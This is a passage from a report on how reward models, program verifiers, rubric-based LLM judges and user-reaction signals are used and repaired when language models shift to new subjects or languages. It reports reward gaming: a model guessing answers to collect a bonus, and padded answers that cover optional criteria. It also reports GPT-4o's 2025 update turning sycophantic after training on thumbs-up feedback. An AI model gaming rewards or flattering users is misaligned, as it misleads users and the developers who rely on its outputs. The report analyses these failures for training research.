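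Verifiers can check parts of an open-ended answer too. For another stage, a language model wrote 14,000 prompts with two to six precise requirements each, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and a short program to check each requirement. Training on these prompts and on long conversations raised the score on a test of precise instructions from 63.8% to 77.8%. The approach would work for prompts on any subject, but it checks only the form of an answer, so an explanation that relied on a repealed law would pass if it had the right number of paragraphs.

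A model in training may also find ways to satisfy a check without doing the task. When Rufus-Air's model was being trained to search the web, it earned a bonus for putting a final answer in a box. It learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so the developers removed the bonus. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes tests of code as harder to exploit than checks on maths answers, so it begins training with code. But a weak test can still pass bad code, such as the withdrawal function that pays first.

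The usual filters on training prompts can remove a new subject by accident. *Rufus-Air* drops maths, science and coding problems that a strong open model, GPT-OSS-120B, never solves, because many of them have faulty answer keys or tests. It also drops problems that its own model nearly always solves. If a subject is so new that the strong model solves none of its problems, the first filter removes the whole subject from training, and the developer sees only a smaller, cleaner dataset. Developers could detect this by counting the prompts each filter removes from each subject.

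Developers disagree about when in training to use the reward model. *Rufus-Air* puts it last, so that the language model has less time to exploit its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues put it first, because it makes answers shorter and less repetitive, which helps later training on maths and code. It also made their models worse at following strict instructions, but verifiers could repair that afterwards, whereas no later stage would correct the reward model's mistakes if it came last. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% on a test of such instructions before any reinforcement learning and 90.2% at the end.

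### Judges with written guidance

When no program can check an answer, a developer can have an LLM judge grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria. *Rufus-Air* uses rubrics for long conversations, with criteria such as avoiding shellfish in a recipe after the user has mentioned an allergy. An answer earns a reward only if it meets every criterion. When the developers added optional criteria, up to about ten per prompt, the model began writing long, repetitive answers to cover as many as possible.

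Writing rubrics by hand for a new subject is slow, and automatically written ones can make judging less accurate. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, had judge models write a rubric for each question before choosing the best answer. On RewardBench 2, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 57.0% to 50.6%. The judge wrote each rubric without seeing the answers, so the rubric often missed what separated them or included a superficial requirement.

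Guidance that the judge reuses for a whole domain worked much better. Yue and colleagues had a language model draft several judging procedures for each domain from 100 cases with the right answers marked, then kept the procedure that did best on those cases. Adding this guidance to the judges' prompts, without training them, brought Qwen3 8B to 70.5% on other cases from the benchmark and raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.3% to 86.8%.

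Some of that gain may come from learning patterns specific to the benchmark. Qwen3 8B improved most on safety questions, from 69.6% to 93.3%, and *UNMASK* had found that refusals could reveal the label on those questions. But such shortcuts can't explain the whole gain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also improved on precise instructions, from 45.0% to 76.1%, and *UNMASK* had found no such clue there.

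Written guidance for a judge is harder to carry over to a new subject. Yue and colleagues reused the guidance written for each of five sets of test questions on the other four. The sets covered chat, factual accuracy and keeping to the question, and the reused guidance made Qwen3 8B less accurate in 13 of 20 combinations. Guidance for judging whether an answer keeps to the question cut its accuracy on factual questions from 52% to roughly 41%. Guidance for maths and reasoning, however, carried over well between benchmarks. On medical questions, even guidance written for the subject significantly improved only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yue and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of medical knowledge the task requires. A judge told to put accuracy before style still can't recognise a wrong dose if it doesn't know the right one.

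A judge could look up the missing facts. None of the studies here measures how much that helps on a new subject, and the closest evidence is mixed. Current legal text greatly improved the answers of Prior and colleagues' models, and judges presumably need the same text. But Shah and colleagues' judges did worse with an incomplete record of replaced documents than with no record at all. Looking things up also slows down an already slow method. For heavy traffic, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* suggests a cascade, in which checks that need less computation come first and the judge sees only some of the answers.

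### Learning from users' reactions

Users' reactions are easy to collect and cover whatever people are currently asking about. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) trained a model to suggest searches, rewarding it according to a predictor of which suggestions people would click. The click score on one task rose from 63.05 to 64.08 with a fixed predictor, and to 70.50 when the researchers updated the predictor in each round. As in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, gains stopped after about three rounds.

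A click on a suggestion is a fairly direct sign that it was useful, but reactions to a chatbot's answers are harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues tried to predict whether users would continue the conversation, add a heart or a thumbs up, give a thumbs down, or write a comment. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs up, and only to select training examples. Annotators' rankings remained the main reward.

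OpenAI gave such reactions more influence when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

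OpenAI's tests before the release hadn't prevented the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Asking a sample of users whether they like a model can't reveal this problem, because the extra reward had trained the model to be liked.

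Unfamiliar subjects increase the risk. A user whose program crashes knows the answer was bad, but one who asks whether an advert needs a label may thank the chatbot for a confident wrong answer and learn of the mistake months later, if at all.

A similar reward can arise without feedback buttons. People tend to share outputs that worked, and developers later train on text that includes them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) simulated this by repeatedly training a 4-billion-parameter model on its own successful plans. Within five generations, the model solved more than twice as many planning problems. The paper proves that this process is a form of reinforcement learning in which outputs kept for training earn a reward. No one specifies that reward explicitly, and the paper warns that it could conflict with a model's safety training.

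### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A developer can also add documents or instructions to the prompt without changing the weights. Supplying the law in force on the relevant date worked well for Prior and colleagues' models. The developer can do this as soon as a new law appears, while even Meta's fast cycle would take about five weeks. The developer can also keep both versions of a law and supply whichever one the question needs, so the model doesn't have to forget anything.

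The drawbacks come later, since every request includes extra text and someone has to keep the collection complete and correctly dated. The model can still reason badly from the right text, as Prior and colleagues found, or give a different decision when someone rewords its instructions, as Palla and colleagues found.

Supplying text to the language model also leaves the reward model unchanged. If the developer later trains on the same subject with a reward model that still scores the old deadline higher, the language model can learn to ignore the new text. The reward model or judge needs to be given the same documents as the model it scores.

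### Which repair fits which shift

For smart contracts, the developer should turn to verifiers first. A compiler and a set of tests that includes an attacker can score any number of new answers, and the number of comments in the code doesn't affect the score. The developer should not use a general reward model on these prompts, at least until people who know Solidity have compared some answers. Strong models are already good at Solidity, so the documentation of the particular application may help them more than further material on the language. Experts still need to judge explanations of a contract.

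For questions about rules on AI-generated content, the order should be nearly reversed. No program can settle most of these questions, and each amendment makes some stored comparisons wrong, so the developer should start by supplying the model with dated text of the rules. Training is still useful for habits that stay correct when the rules change, such as checking which date and country a question concerns or quoting the provision that an answer relies on. A small set of questions that lawyers recheck after every amendment would be more useful here than thousands of thumbs-up ratings.

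Developers have fewer ways to avoid collecting data when the shift is to a new language. Adding documents to a prompt won't teach a model Burmese, although telling it to reason in English can help with maths and science. Checks on final answers work in any language, but developers need native speakers to compare answers for tone and natural phrasing, and to test any multilingual judge they have trained on those qualities. If the old data contains a few hundred Burmese prompts, reweighting can give them more influence while developers collect more. If the language was also rare in pretraining, new comparisons alone probably won't be enough.

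The developer also has to make sure the model replies in the right language. When the model's reasoning or answer to an English prompt contained words from another language, Wang and colleagues scored the response ten points below the worst in its batch. The same rule for Burmese prompts would penalize the model for reasoning in English, so a developer should apply it only to the final answer. The developer should also make allowances for users who mix languages themselves.
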